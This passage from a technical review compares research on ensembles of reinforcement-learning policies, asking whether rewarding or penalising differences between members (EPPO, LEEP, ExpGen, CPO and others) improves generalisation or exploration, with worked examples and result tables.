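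The battery study rules out this explanation more convincingly. On the training houses, the ensembles with and without the term did equally well, and both did worse than the single policy. The term helped only in new houses and months. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that pushing policies apart improves generalisation itself. But the benefit may not have come from combining different decisions, because the members acted while they trained, so the term also changed the experience from which the shared critic learned.

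### Ways of combining the members' actions

Zhumabekov and colleagues compared three ways of turning four charging rates into one. Their main method weights each member's action $a_i$ by the inverse of its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so the most certain members count most:

$$a = \frac{\sum_i a_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

Suppose that three members propose 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the ensemble charges the battery at a rate of 0.30. A simple average would give 0.20, and following only the most certain member would give 0.40.

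The table gives the reduction in cost, in percentage points, that came from adding the diversity term to each kind of ensemble:

| Rule | 40 episodes | 80 episodes | 120 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Most certain member only | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Average weighted by certainty | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The simple average, the closest to EPPO's rule, benefited least. With the term, the weighted average did significantly better than the simple average at all three points, but not significantly better than following the most certain member. Zhumabekov and colleagues conclude that the ensemble benefits when its members differ in certainty as well as in actions.

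The diversity term helped about as much when the agent followed its most certain member as when it used the weighted average. This complicates the usual explanation for ensembles, that averaging cancels the members' errors, because following one member involves no averaging. Varied members may make it more likely that a suitable one is available, and certainty may identify it. Alternatively, the term may have improved the members themselves through the shared critic. Testing each member alone on the new houses would help to distinguish these explanations.

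### When members differ too much

EPPO without its ensemble loss, but still with the diversity term, had a price advantage of 6.38 in the 2019 test, 2.44 below the full method and 1.05 below a single policy. Pushing members apart appears to be harmful when nothing in the loss makes them work together. However, Yang and colleagues did not test a version that lacked both terms, so the members might have done badly without the ensemble loss in any case. In the later test, the version with only the diversity term scored 5.51, slightly above the single policy's 5.30.

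*SEERL* (2020) selects policies after training instead of adding a term to their training loss. It trains one agent with a learning rate that repeatedly falls to nearly zero and then jumps back up. Each jump moves the network away from the solution it has settled on, so the algorithm saves a copy of the policy just before. It then chooses an ensemble from these copies by minimising the square of a score that adds up errors and subtracts KL divergence from the other policies. Squaring the score makes the selection favour moderate differences. For example, if a policy's error in a state scores 1 and divergence has full weight, an average divergence of 1 brings the score to the ideal value of 0, but a divergence of 3 gives −2, whose square is 4.

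The saved copies did better on the game Breakout than an ensemble of independently trained policies, even though the independent policies had larger KL divergences from one another. The paper argues that policies with too little in common cannot produce a useful majority. Among ensembles of three policies drawn from the same pool of five, some diversity helped, but the most diverse ensemble did not do best.

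This is weak evidence that extreme diversity hurts in general. The comparison among subsets covers one game and one pool of policies, and it does not separate the effect of diversity from that of policy quality, because a copy from early in training is likely to be both weaker and more unlike the others. The paper also tests policies only in the environments where they trained. When Yang and colleagues applied SEERL to their trading task, its price advantage was lower than the single policy's in the 2019 test (7.03 against 7.43) and higher in the later test (5.52 against 5.30).

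Shitanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for robot training, where follower policies collect data for a leader. In an earlier method of this kind, a bonus for random actions could speed up learning but often made some followers behave very differently from the leader. Their method limits that difference, and it learned faster and scored higher than the earlier one on tasks such as handling objects with a robot hand. Only the leader's performance counts in this setup, and it was tested on the same tasks it trained on.

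### Transfer with further training

Some researchers push policies apart to prepare for a new task, then let the agent train again. *DEFT* (Adebola, Sharma and Shivakumar, 2022) adds a term that rewards the squared distance between two members' average actions, passed through a function that levels off. Increasing the distance from 0 to 2 raises the reward by 0.48, but increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.02, so members gain little by becoming ever more extreme.

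Four simulated four-legged robots, called Ants, were first trained with the same reward for running in any direction. Some learned to run in different directions, and one learned to run in circles. A new policy then trained on a related task, with an extra loss term that kept it near whichever of the four policies it already resembled most. When the new task was to run diagonally, the new policy did about as well as the best of the four did after further training. In a simple maze, it learned much better than two of the four did with ordinary further training, and about as well as the other two.

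The method did not help a two-legged robot on a slippery floor. Two members had learned different gaits on normal ground, one of them close to hopping. A policy that could only switch between these fixed gaits never scored above 400, whereas a single policy scored over 1,000 after ordinary further training. Although their gaits differed, neither member had learned to cope with low friction.

Adebola and colleagues did not repeat the transfer with members trained without the diversity term, so these experiments do not isolate its effect. A small navigation test suggests the comparison would have been worthwhile. Without the term, two policies happened to take different routes around an obstacle. With the term at a strength of 0.01, they again took different routes, but at 0.1 they followed the same route and separated only after the obstacle's corner. Most of the experiments had very few runs,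 and some curves average only two.

### Newer ensembles

Few later studies have repeated the comparison with and without a diversity term. Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) tested policy ensembles on unseen contexts but left the differences between members to chance. *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (Holzer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a KL diversity term with varied training data. It reports that its ensembles outperformed some of the individual agents, reducing the largest fall in value by up to 4.17% and raising the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their variability, by up to 0.21. These figures compare whole ensembles with single agents, so the diversity term's contribution is unknown.

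In one preliminary experiment, Holzer and colleagues trained three agents with different algorithms on 30 days of stock prices for 30 large American companies, tested them on the next five days, and repeated this over a rolling window. The ensemble averaged the agents' action probabilities, and the standard deviation of its returns was about half that of the individual agents. Simple averaging could account for much of this reduction, since averaging three equally variable, uncorrelated returns would reduce the standard deviation to 58% of one agent's.

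## Experiments that do not reward diversity

In the trading tests, having several members helped more than making them differ. Other researchers have built ensembles that do not reward members for differing. Weltevrede and colleagues copy one agent several times and leave the differences between the copies to chance. Ghosh and colleagues penalise members for disagreeing. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, neither reward nor penalise disagreement, but make the agent explore when members disagree. Each method raised returns in some unseen contexts, although the penalty on disagreement did badly in most games when Zisselman and colleagues tested it more widely.

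### Copies of one agent

Weltevrede and colleagues first tested their theory on the robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the goal. They wrote the teacher by hand instead of training it. It applied one pair of joint torques for the first 12 steps and another pair after that, which worked equally well at every shoulder position. Each student was a small network that learned to reproduce the torques from the positions of the shoulder, elbow and hand.

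On the shoulder positions used in training, every version earned about 1.17, the same as the teacher. The table gives the returns on new positions, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Students | Training positions | Return on new positions | Shortfall from 1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

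With four training positions, increasing the number of students from one to 100 removed about half of the shortfall. Training a single student on eight positions instead of four removed 85% of it. However, adding students requires only more computation, whereas added positions are new contexts, and in a real task the teacher would first have to learn to act well in them.

The returns do not follow the theoretical bound closely. The part of the bound that depends on the number of students shrinks much more from one to ten students than from ten to 100, but the return rose by 0.08 over the first increase and 0.12 over the second. This may be because most of the return is a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so a slightly more accurate arm can gain a lot by reaching a goal it would have narrowly missed.

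More varied data can also come from contexts the agent already has. In a second version of the task, the arm started in a different random pose in each of four training contexts. A single student that copied the teacher in these four situations earned a return of 0.39 in new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues then added 12 starting situations in the same contexts. The return rose to 0.48 when the added poses came from the other contexts, which completes the rotational symmetry the theory requires, and to 0.49 when they were random. Wider coverage therefore seems to have mattered more than the symmetry.

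The improvement was small, since the same students earned 1.11 and 1.14 in training. It also relied on a teacher agent that had trained on the full range of shoulder positions and poses, including those in the test. A teacher trained on only four contexts might have given its students poor examples from unfamiliar poses.

Four Rooms is a harder test. The agent walks through a grid of four connected rooms to reach a goal, and the contexts differ in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent. The teacher was a PPO agent that trained for 8 million steps on 200 layouts. It earned 0.92 on those layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues trained one student or ten on each of three datasets, all with 500,000 states:

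- **Teacher:** the teacher's episodes from the usual starting points.
- **Explore-Go:** the teacher's episodes after a separate exploration policy had first moved the agent for up to 50 steps.
- **Mixed:** half teacher episodes, and half states that the exploration policy visited on its own.

Ten students did better than one on new layouts with every dataset. Students trained on the Explore-Go and Mixed datasets did significantly better than those trained on the Teacher dataset, and ten students trained on the Explore-Go dataset did significantly better than the original agent. On the training layouts, the ten-student ensembles earned 0.92 with all three datasets, the same as the teacher, so the improvement on new layouts cannot have come from playing the training layouts better. EPPO's trading results do not rule out that its improvement came from better performance on the training data.

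Comparing the students with their teacher also helps to separate the effect of varied data from that of averaging. The teacher had trained from starting points that an exploration policy reached, so the Explore-Go dataset gave the students roughly the same variety. Their advantage over the teacher is therefore more likely to come from copying and averaging than from wider experience. Copying alone may explain part of the advantage. Weltevrede and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fresh network that copied a finished agent sometimes outperformed it, perhaps because training targets stay fixed in copying but keep changing in reinforcement learning.

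Varied states helped only when the students had good actions to copy. In the main experiment, the students learned the teacher's action probabilities in every state, including states that only the exploration policy had reached. When Weltevrede and colleagues used behaviour cloning instead, the students saw only the action that the acting policy took. Students trained on the Mixed dataset then did considerably worse, because half of its actions came from a policy that ignores the goal.

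Collecting the Explore-Go dataset took about 12% as many environment steps as training the teacher, but training ten students nearly doubled the total computing time. Each student took about ten minutes on the same computer that trained the teacher in two hours. Weltevrede and colleagues did not test a single student with ten times the parameters, so it is unclear whether an ensemble is the best use of the extra parameters.

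### Pulling the members together

All the students in an ensemble copy the same teacher, so they have little reason to differ on training states. Ghosh and colleagues begin with members that do have a reason to differ, and then restrain them. Their algorithm is called LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP, and works as follows:

1. For each of four policies, draw a bagged sample of the 200 training levels.
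2. Let each policy play levels from its own sample.
3. Form the combined policy from the highest probability that any member gives to each action, rescaled.
4. Update each policy with PPO, adding a penalty for its KL divergence from the combined policy in the states it has just visited.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then use the combined policy on new levels.

The loss for member $i$ is:

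$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\max}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\max}$ is the combined policy, which the update treats as fixed, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty.

The effect of the penalty depends on the resampling. A level in one member's sample has a 37% chance of being absent from any other member's sample, so for about three quarters of the levels a member plays, at least one of the other three members has never trained on the level. Suppose one member has memorised a maze and gives 0.98 to turning left at a junction, while another has never trained there and gives 0.50 to each direction. The combined policy of these two gives 0.66 to left and 0.34 to right, and the first member's divergence from it is 0.33. If the second member also gave 0.98 to left, the divergence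 would be zero. A member is therefore penalised for being confident where the others are not, as happens when its confidence rests on a memorised level, but not for relying on features that lead all the members to the same action.

Ghosh and colleagues set the penalty strength to $\alpha = 1$ after trying 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on Maze. The theorem that motivates the penalty would require a strength of about 3.5 million in that game and uses the square root of the divergence, so its guarantee does not apply to the practical algorithm.

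The four members together used as many environment steps as the single PPO policy, and each member received as many updates as that policy. Over five runs per game, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish with less variation between runs. Ghosh and colleagues chose these games because agents generalise poorly in them. When they trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

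Ghosh and colleagues tested variants of LEEP on Maze and Heist to find out which parts of the method mattered. An ensemble with no penalty, which acted on an equal mixture of its members, beat the single PPO policy but did worse than LEEP. A version of LEEP that averaged the members' probabilities instead of taking the highest also did worse than the full method.

The first result suggests that the penalty helps, but the unpenalised ensemble also combined its members by a different rule, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Comparing the two versions that average, one with the penalty and one without, would isolate it better, but Ghosh and colleagues discuss each only in relation to full LEEP. They also did not include a single network with four times the parameters.

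Pulling policies together does not always help. Distral, an earlier multi-task method, trains separate policies and draws them towards a shared one. In the same experiments it learned the training levels faster than LEEP but did not generalise as well. Ghosh and colleagues stress that each LEEP member trains on a broad, overlapping sample of levels, whereas multi-task methods give each policy a single level or a separate share of the levels.

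More recent support comes from *Representation Convergence* (2025), which reports that policies become less sensitive to irrelevant image features when they learn from one another's outputs. It also proves that such robustness improves generalisation.

### Exploring when the members disagree

Zisselman and colleagues based their method, ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), on their finding that policies trained to explore generalise better to new levels than policies trained to earn the game's reward.

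An exploration policy is trained to visit as many different states as possible within an episode. At each step, its reward increases with the difference between a downsampled version of the current image and the second most similar downsampled image from earlier in the episode. A memory unit lets the policy keep track of where it has been. In Maze, it learns to walk down every corridor and to avoid the cheese, because reaching the cheese ends the episode.

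The table shows how much of their training return the policies lost on new levels, after training on 200 levels:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The 1.7% loss may be an underestimate. In a separate search over settings, the exploration policy lost 7.7% in Maze with the setting that Zisselman and colleagues adopted, and up to 19.7% with others. Even these losses are far smaller than 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that reward leads to one specific behaviour in each level, which a network can memorise, while a policy that has only learned to explore has no information about where the rewards were.

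ExpGen combines this exploration policy with ten ordinary PPO policies, trained without a diversity term or a penalty for disagreement. At each step in a new level, each of the ten policies samples an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, to try to reach a state where the ten agree again. With a fixed number of steps, the agent could get trapped between two states, with the exploration policy moving it one way and the ensemble moving it back.

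The number of members that must agree varies by game. If seven members draw left, two draw right and one draws up, the agent can go left in Maze, where six must agree, but explores in Heist, where eight must agree.

On new levels, ExpGen scored 8.3 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist, while a single policy scored 5.6 and 2.4. Each success in these games earns 10, so ExpGen finished 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. In Heist, it also did better on the training levels (9.4 against 6.1), so some of its gain there came from playing better in general.

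A further experiment on Maze shows where the improvement came from:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| One policy with a memory unit | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random action on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

An ensemble that acted at random when its members disagreed gained 0.6 over the single policy. Replacing those random actions with a learned exploration policy added another 2.0, or 77% of the total gain. The learned policy keeps reaching new states, whereas random actions do not.

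The scores also fall in the same order as in Ghosh and colleagues' results, where an unpenalised ensemble beat a single policy and lost to LEEP. This is not a replication, because the two ensembles here differ in their number of members and in how they act on disagreement.

The number of members made little difference to ExpGen. Its score on new levels of Maze was 8.02 with four members, 8.15 with six, 8.00 with eight and 8.22 with ten.

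ExpGen uses far more experience than a single policy. If each of its eleven networks trained for the standard 25 million steps, the total was 275 million. Extra experience alone does not seem to explain the gain, since a single PPO policy trained for 50 million steps scored only 5.8 in Maze and 2.5 in Heist. Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a mixture of the game's reward and the exploration reward. The best mixture improved on PPO in Maze but did worse than ExpGen.

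Exploring can be more dangerous than it is in Maze. Zisselman and colleagues warn that where one wrong action leads to disaster, an agent should limit its exploration, for example by ruling out actions that an additional ensemble predicts to be dangerous.

### Results across all 16 games

Zisselman and colleagues also compared the methods on every Procgen game, training PPO and LEEP for 25 million steps. The scores below are for new levels. The last column shows how many of ExpGen's ten members must agree before the agent acts on their choice.

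| Game | Policy without an image | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | Members that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 8 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Jumper | 3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 2 |
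| Climber | 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 2 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Leaper | 3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 1 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 1 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 1 |

LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish and did worse in the other 13 games. In StarPilot it scored 3.2, barely better than playing without an image, while PPO scored 24.9.

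In the worst cases, LEEP did not learn to play even the training levels. It scored 5.3 on StarPilot's training levels, where PPO scored 29.0, and 0.3 on BossFight's, where PPO scored 8.0. Even with training doubled to 50 million steps, it scored 1.9 on Miner's training levels, where PPO scored 12.9. One possible cause is the strength of the penalty, which Ghosh and colleagues had tuned on Maze. Early in training, a member that discovers a good action is the only one to favour it, so the penalty pulls it back towards the others. Another is that each member collects only a quarter of the data.

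The comparison may not be entirely fair to LEEP. Zisselman and colleagues ran the original code with the recommended settings and corresponded with its authors, but could not reproduce the published scores in some games, which they do not name. For those games they used the published scores, which they say gives LEEP an advantage. But Ghosh and colleagues tested only four games, so the low scores in the other twelve come from Zisselman and colleagues' runs.

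Training time explains why Ghosh and colleagues found that LEEP beat PPO in Dodgeball, while the table shows LEEP slightly behind. After 50 million steps, LEEP was ahead, with 4.6 against PPO's 3.7, and it led PPO in five of the ten games on which Zisselman and colleagues trained agents for that long.

ExpGen beat PPO in 13 games, tied in FruitBot and lost in Plunder and Leaper. Zisselman and colleagues slightly overstate its advantage over LEEP, which did better in Leaper. The last column shows that not every gain came from exploring. Where one member is enough for agreement, as in StarPilot, the agent never explores, so ExpGen's lead of 6.1 points there must have another source, such as differences between its own PPO runs and the earlier ones that supplied the baseline. Zisselman and colleagues also describe no separate validation levels for choosing the thresholds, so that choice may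 have inflated ExpGen's scores in the games where it does explore.

Averaging over the 16 games requires a common scale, on which 0 is the score without an image and 1 is roughly the best achievable:

| Method | Average on new levels |
|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.17 |
| PPO | 0.31 |
| ExpGen | 0.42 |
| IDAAC | 0.50 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC members | 0.58 |

Maze and Heist account for 77% of ExpGen's gain over PPO. Raileanu and Fergus's IDAAC separates choosing actions from predicting the return and discourages the policy from relying on accidental features of a level. It does much better than PPO in games such as BigFish and Plunder but no better in Maze, where it scores 5.6. Building ExpGen from IDAAC members keeps most of the strengths of both. Learning to ignore accidental features and exploring when unsure therefore appear to solve different problems.

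These scores date from 2021 to 2023, so they are not current records. Newer papers do not always aim for or reach higher scores. The 2026 work on stabilising deep Q-learning averaged 0.40 on the same kind of scale, below ExpGen with IDAAC members. *Representation Convergence* does not claim the best results, and Weltevrede and colleagues did not use Procgen. None of these papers establishes the best score as of 2026.

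### How rewarding and penalising disagreement can both help

Yang and colleagues report that rewarding members for differing improves an ensemble, while Ghosh and colleagues report that penalising members for differing also improves one. These findings are compatible because each study compared its own reward or penalty with using none, and the studies used different tasks and ensembles that started from different points.

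EPPO's members all learn from the same data, and its loss trains them to act well together. Both make the members alike, and they seldom disagreed even without the diversity term. LEEP's members play different levels and collect their own data, so only the penalty keeps them similar. If some intermediate amount of disagreement is best, increasing it could help EPPO and reducing it could help LEEP. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often LEEP's members disagreed, so this explanation remains untested.

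The two terms are also less opposed than they sound. The table applies them to two members that choose between left and right:

| Members | LEEP's penalty for each | EPPO's overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.9 to left | 0 | 0.82 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both give 0.5 to each direction | 0 | 0.50 |

LEEP's penalty applies when members disagree, and EPPO's is largest when they confidently agree. Both can fall if the members become less decisive. Moving from the second row to the third removes LEEP's penalty, and moving from the first row to the third lowers EPPO's. Less decisive members can help in an unfamiliar maze for the same reason as in the guessing game. Zisselman and colleagues interpret LEEP's penalty this way, as in effect encouraging random actions where the members disagree.

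Randomness alone cannot explain LEEP's gains, because the PPO baseline also had a bonus for random actions. LEEP's penalty, by contrast, adds randomness mainly where members trained on different levels would act differently. The ExpGen results suggest that this is still a crude way to use disagreement. In Maze, purposeful exploration gained much more than random actions, without changing how much the members differed.

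The effect of a diversity term also depends on the task. Hesitating does little harm in a maze but can end the game in StarPilot, where the player must dodge enemy fire. A trading agent's unseen states are later months of a similar market, and exploration cannot reveal the right price in advance. If a diversity term helps in one of these settings, that gives little reason to expect it to help in another.

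A direct test would train one algorithm on the same levels and vary only one coefficient, from a penalty on disagreement, through zero, to a reward for it. Abe and colleagues varied the coefficient this way for image classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues tried only penalties, and Yang and colleagues tried only rewards.

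## Experiments in which diverse members collect the training data

Differences among ensemble members can help even if the members never combine their decisions, because members that act during training collect different data. One member may try the left corridor of a maze and another the right, and if they pool their experience, both can learn what lies in each corridor. A drawback of pooling is that each member learns largely from actions that other members chose.

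Most experiments on this trade-off measure return in the training environment, so their findings about how differences among members affect learning may not carry over to unseen states.

### Members that learn mostly from one another

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, measured the harm from pooling experience in ensembles of ten members, each with its own Q-function. In each training episode, one randomly chosen member played from start to finish. All ten stored their experience in a shared memory, called a replay buffer, and trained on random samples from it, so each member produced only about 10% of the data it learned from. For video games, the method was Bootstrapped DQN, from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). In that earlier paper, larger ensembles learned the game Breakout faster, but a few members were enough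 for most of the benefit.

Lin and colleagues trained ensembles on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each and on four simulated robot tasks for a million steps each. The baseline was a single agent trained on the same amount of data, with a network the same size as one ensemble member's. They measured return only in the games and tasks used for training.

They evaluated each trained ensemble in two ways. Either one random member played each episode, or all ten chose every action together, by majority vote in Atari and by averaging in the robot tasks. Since both scores come from the same training run, they separate the effect of pooled experience from the effect of combining decisions:

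| Comparison | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One member against an agent trained alone | Learning from pooled experience | Worse in most Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks |
| All members together against one member | Combining decisions | Much better in almost all Atari games |

In the Humanoid task, with a small replay buffer, individual members scored roughly 3,000 points less than the agent trained alone. Combining the members often, but not always, made up for such losses.

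In most Atari games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, the ensemble's members individually did worse than that agent. The improvement therefore came mainly from voting, although earlier work had often credited better exploration. Many earlier papers reported only the combined score, which does not show whether the members did worse alone. EPPO's gains on Atari may also come mainly from combining its members. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to exploration but do not report each member's score.

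### Why pooled experience is hard to learn from

Lin and colleagues suspected that members did badly because they produced so little of their own data. To test this, they trained pairs of agents on the same samples, with an active agent playing 90% of the episodes and a passive one playing 10%. This amounts to an ensemble of ten in which nine members are identical.

The passive agent scored far lower. The gap was about as large as the one between an ensemble member and an agent trained alone, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. The passive agent's gap shrank when it played a larger share of the episodes.

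A likely mechanism is that an agent corrects its mistakes by acting on them. If its Q-function overestimates an action's value, the agent will take that action, get a poor result and lower the estimate. If other ensemble members control most episodes and avoid the action, the data rarely contain it and the error can persist.

Ensemble members outscored the passive agents, even though both generated about 10% of the data they trained on, so the experiment does not show that varied data are harmful. The rest of each member's data came from nine different policies, compared with one for each passive agent. The wider range of states probably helped, although Lin and colleagues did not test this directly.

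They tried several ways to remove the loss:

| Change | Effect on individual members |
|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | Helped in two robot tasks, but the gap largely remained in the four Atari games tested |
| Drawing at least half of each member's training samples from its own episodes | No improvement |
| Choosing a new member to act at every step | No improvement |
| Training each member on its own random subset of the data | Worse |
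| Fewer members, or members that share network layers | Better, but voting then helped less |

The trade-off is clearest in the last row, where Lin and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the members' votes. As this entropy fell, members learned better from one another's data but had less to gain from voting.

Their partial remedy, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), keeps the networks separate. Each network learns to predict the returns of all ten members' policies, but it uses only the prediction for its own policy to choose actions. The extra predictions may help a network learn features useful for actions its own policy rarely takes.

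CERL reduced the Humanoid gap from roughly 3,000 points to around 500, and its ensembles had the best combined scores in both Atari and the robot tasks. CERL adds at most 5% to the number of parameters in the Atari networks, and adding that many parameters without the extra predictions had almost no effect. Sharing three layers also improved individual members in Atari, but the voting ensemble did no better than one with separate networks, probably because its members had become too similar.

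### How much another policy's data are worth

When a leader policy learns from its followers' data, it weights each action by its own probability relative to the follower's. Shitanda and colleagues use the effective sample size to measure how much is lost when these weights are uneven:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. Four samples with a weight of 1 each have an effective size of 16/4 = 4. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, they still add up to 4, but the effective size is 16/13.72, or about 1.2.

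Small differences between policies add up when a robot has many joints. Suppose a policy controls 24 joints independently and draws each command from a normal distribution. If the follower's average command is $d$ standard deviations from the leader's at every joint, and both policies have the same standard deviations, the effective share of the follower's samples is about $e^{-24d^2}$:

| Difference at each joint, in standard deviations | Effective share of samples |
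|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 2% |

Shitanda and colleagues ran 24,576 copies of a robot simulation at once and divided them among one leader and five followers. In the earlier method SAPG, each follower learns only from its own data, and nothing keeps it near the leader. Their own method, Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), adds a term to each follower's loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \text{leader}}\Big[\ln \pi_F(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(A_F(s,a)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

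This term trains the follower $\pi_F$ to copy the leader's actions, giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage under the follower's own estimate $A_F$. It comes from a constraint on the KL divergence between the two policies. In the experiments, smaller values of $\lambda$ kept the followers closer to the leader.

When a simulated hand with 24 joints had to turn an object, SAPG's effective sample size was 2.2% of the number of samples, while CPO's was between 76% and 94%, depending on $\lambda$. CPO outperformed SAPG across this range, so precise tuning of $\lambda$ seems unnecessary. Maximising the effective sample size would also be counterproductive, because it is highest when all the policies are identical and the followers explore nothing new.

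The table gives the scores on six manipulation tasks after 20 billion steps, averaged over five runs. In population-based training (PBT), several policies train with different settings, and copies of stronger ones, with new settings, regularly replace the weakest.

| Task | Single PPO policy | PBT | SAPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hand | 10,661 | 10,294 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Allegro Hand | 10,439 | 13,239 | 11,989 | 14,421 |
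| Regrasping | 0.76 | 35.26 | 37.20 | 37.44 |
| Reorientation | 1.04 | 2.92 | 38.79 | 43.75 |
| Throwing | 15.69 | 19.08 | 22.51 | 21.69 |
| Reorientation with two arms | 1.41 | 26.43 | 5.11 | 35.30 |

A single PPO policy barely learned three of these tasks, so having several policies mattered. But letting the followers move far from the leader hurt performance. In the Shadow Hand and single-arm reorientation tasks, where several of SAPG's followers did so, CPO did better. In regrasping, SAPG's followers stayed close to the leader without any constraint, and the two methods tied. In simpler tasks such as walking, PBT learned fastest, so the benefits of wide exploration may outweigh its drawbacks when a task is easy.

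CPO also rewards followers that a classifier can tell apart, but this reward contributed little. Shitanda and colleagues set its strength to zero in eight of their ten tasks, and removing it from the other two made only a marginal difference. Even with the reward, the classifier ended up identifying the six policies no better than random guessing. CPO's advantage over SAPG therefore came almost entirely from limiting diversity. All these scores come from the training tasks.

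### Members that become the same

Members can also become so similar that they add nothing. In *Can K Heads Explore Better Than One in Online Reinforcement Learning?* (ICML 2026), Jha, Kar and colleagues describe how this happens with generative policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. Such a policy learns to reproduce sampled actions, with more weight on those with high Q-values.

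If several policies share one Q-function, they all receive the same weights on actions. Suppose these weights are proportional to $e^Q$ and the Q-function rates two actions at 1 and 2. Every policy then learns to choose the second action 73% of the time, whatever its initial parameters. Training each policy on a different random subset of the data does not help, because every subset favours the same actions on average. Jha and colleagues prove that the policies collapse into a single function, and that this collapse does not occur in standard ensembles whose policies draw actions from normal distributions.

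The solution is to give each policy its own Q-function. If a second Q-function rates the same two actions at 2 and 1.5, its policy learns to choose the second action only 38% of the time. While refining noise into an action, the method also chooses actions on which the policies disagree. It outperformed a single generative policy on simulated walking and running tasks, with the largest gains where exploration mattered most. The scores are from the training tasks, and the gain combines the effects of separate Q-functions and the new exploration rule.

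Policies can also become similar without such a flaw in the loss. *Bag of Policies for Distributional Deep Exploration* (2023) reports that the benefit of adding members levels off as their policies become more correlated, and therefore recommends small ensembles.

Sheikh and Bölöni studied the collapse in Q-functions that do not explore separately. In MaxminDQN, one of their two algorithms, the agent counters overestimation by acting on the lowest of several estimates for each action. If an action is worth 5 and two networks estimate 4 and 6, the agent uses 4, but taking the lower estimate changes nothing if both have converged on 6. The other algorithm averages the estimates. Because the agent chooses every action from one combined Q-function, their work tests the effect of diversity on value estimates more than on exploration.

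Without a diversity term, the similarity of two networks' outputs after training was above 96% in almost all cases. With one, it was around 90%. One of Sheikh and Bölöni's five terms is the Gini coefficient of the sizes of the networks' weights:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\ell_i - \ell_j|}{2N^2\,\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the overall size of network $i$'s weights, $\bar\ell$ is the average size and $N$ is the number of networks. Two networks of sizes 10 and 12 have a coefficient of 4/88, or about 0.045, and training favours a higher coefficient.

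Sheikh and Bölöni tested the five terms on three small games, with five runs per setting, and measured return in the same games. The best version at least doubled the return in PixelCopter and raised it by at least 50% in Asterix. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they plotted only the best term for each game and algorithm, after choosing its strength from several values.

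All five terms were also compared using z-scores, which express each result as a number of standard deviations from the average. The ensembles without a diversity term scored about −2 in many settings, which shows that the terms helped consistently but not by how much. If five versions do equally well and a sixth does worse, the sixth always scores −2.24, whether it is 1% or 50% behind. The gains may also have a cause other than diversity, since the terms change the size of the weights, which can itself affect learning.

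### From wider experience to unseen contexts

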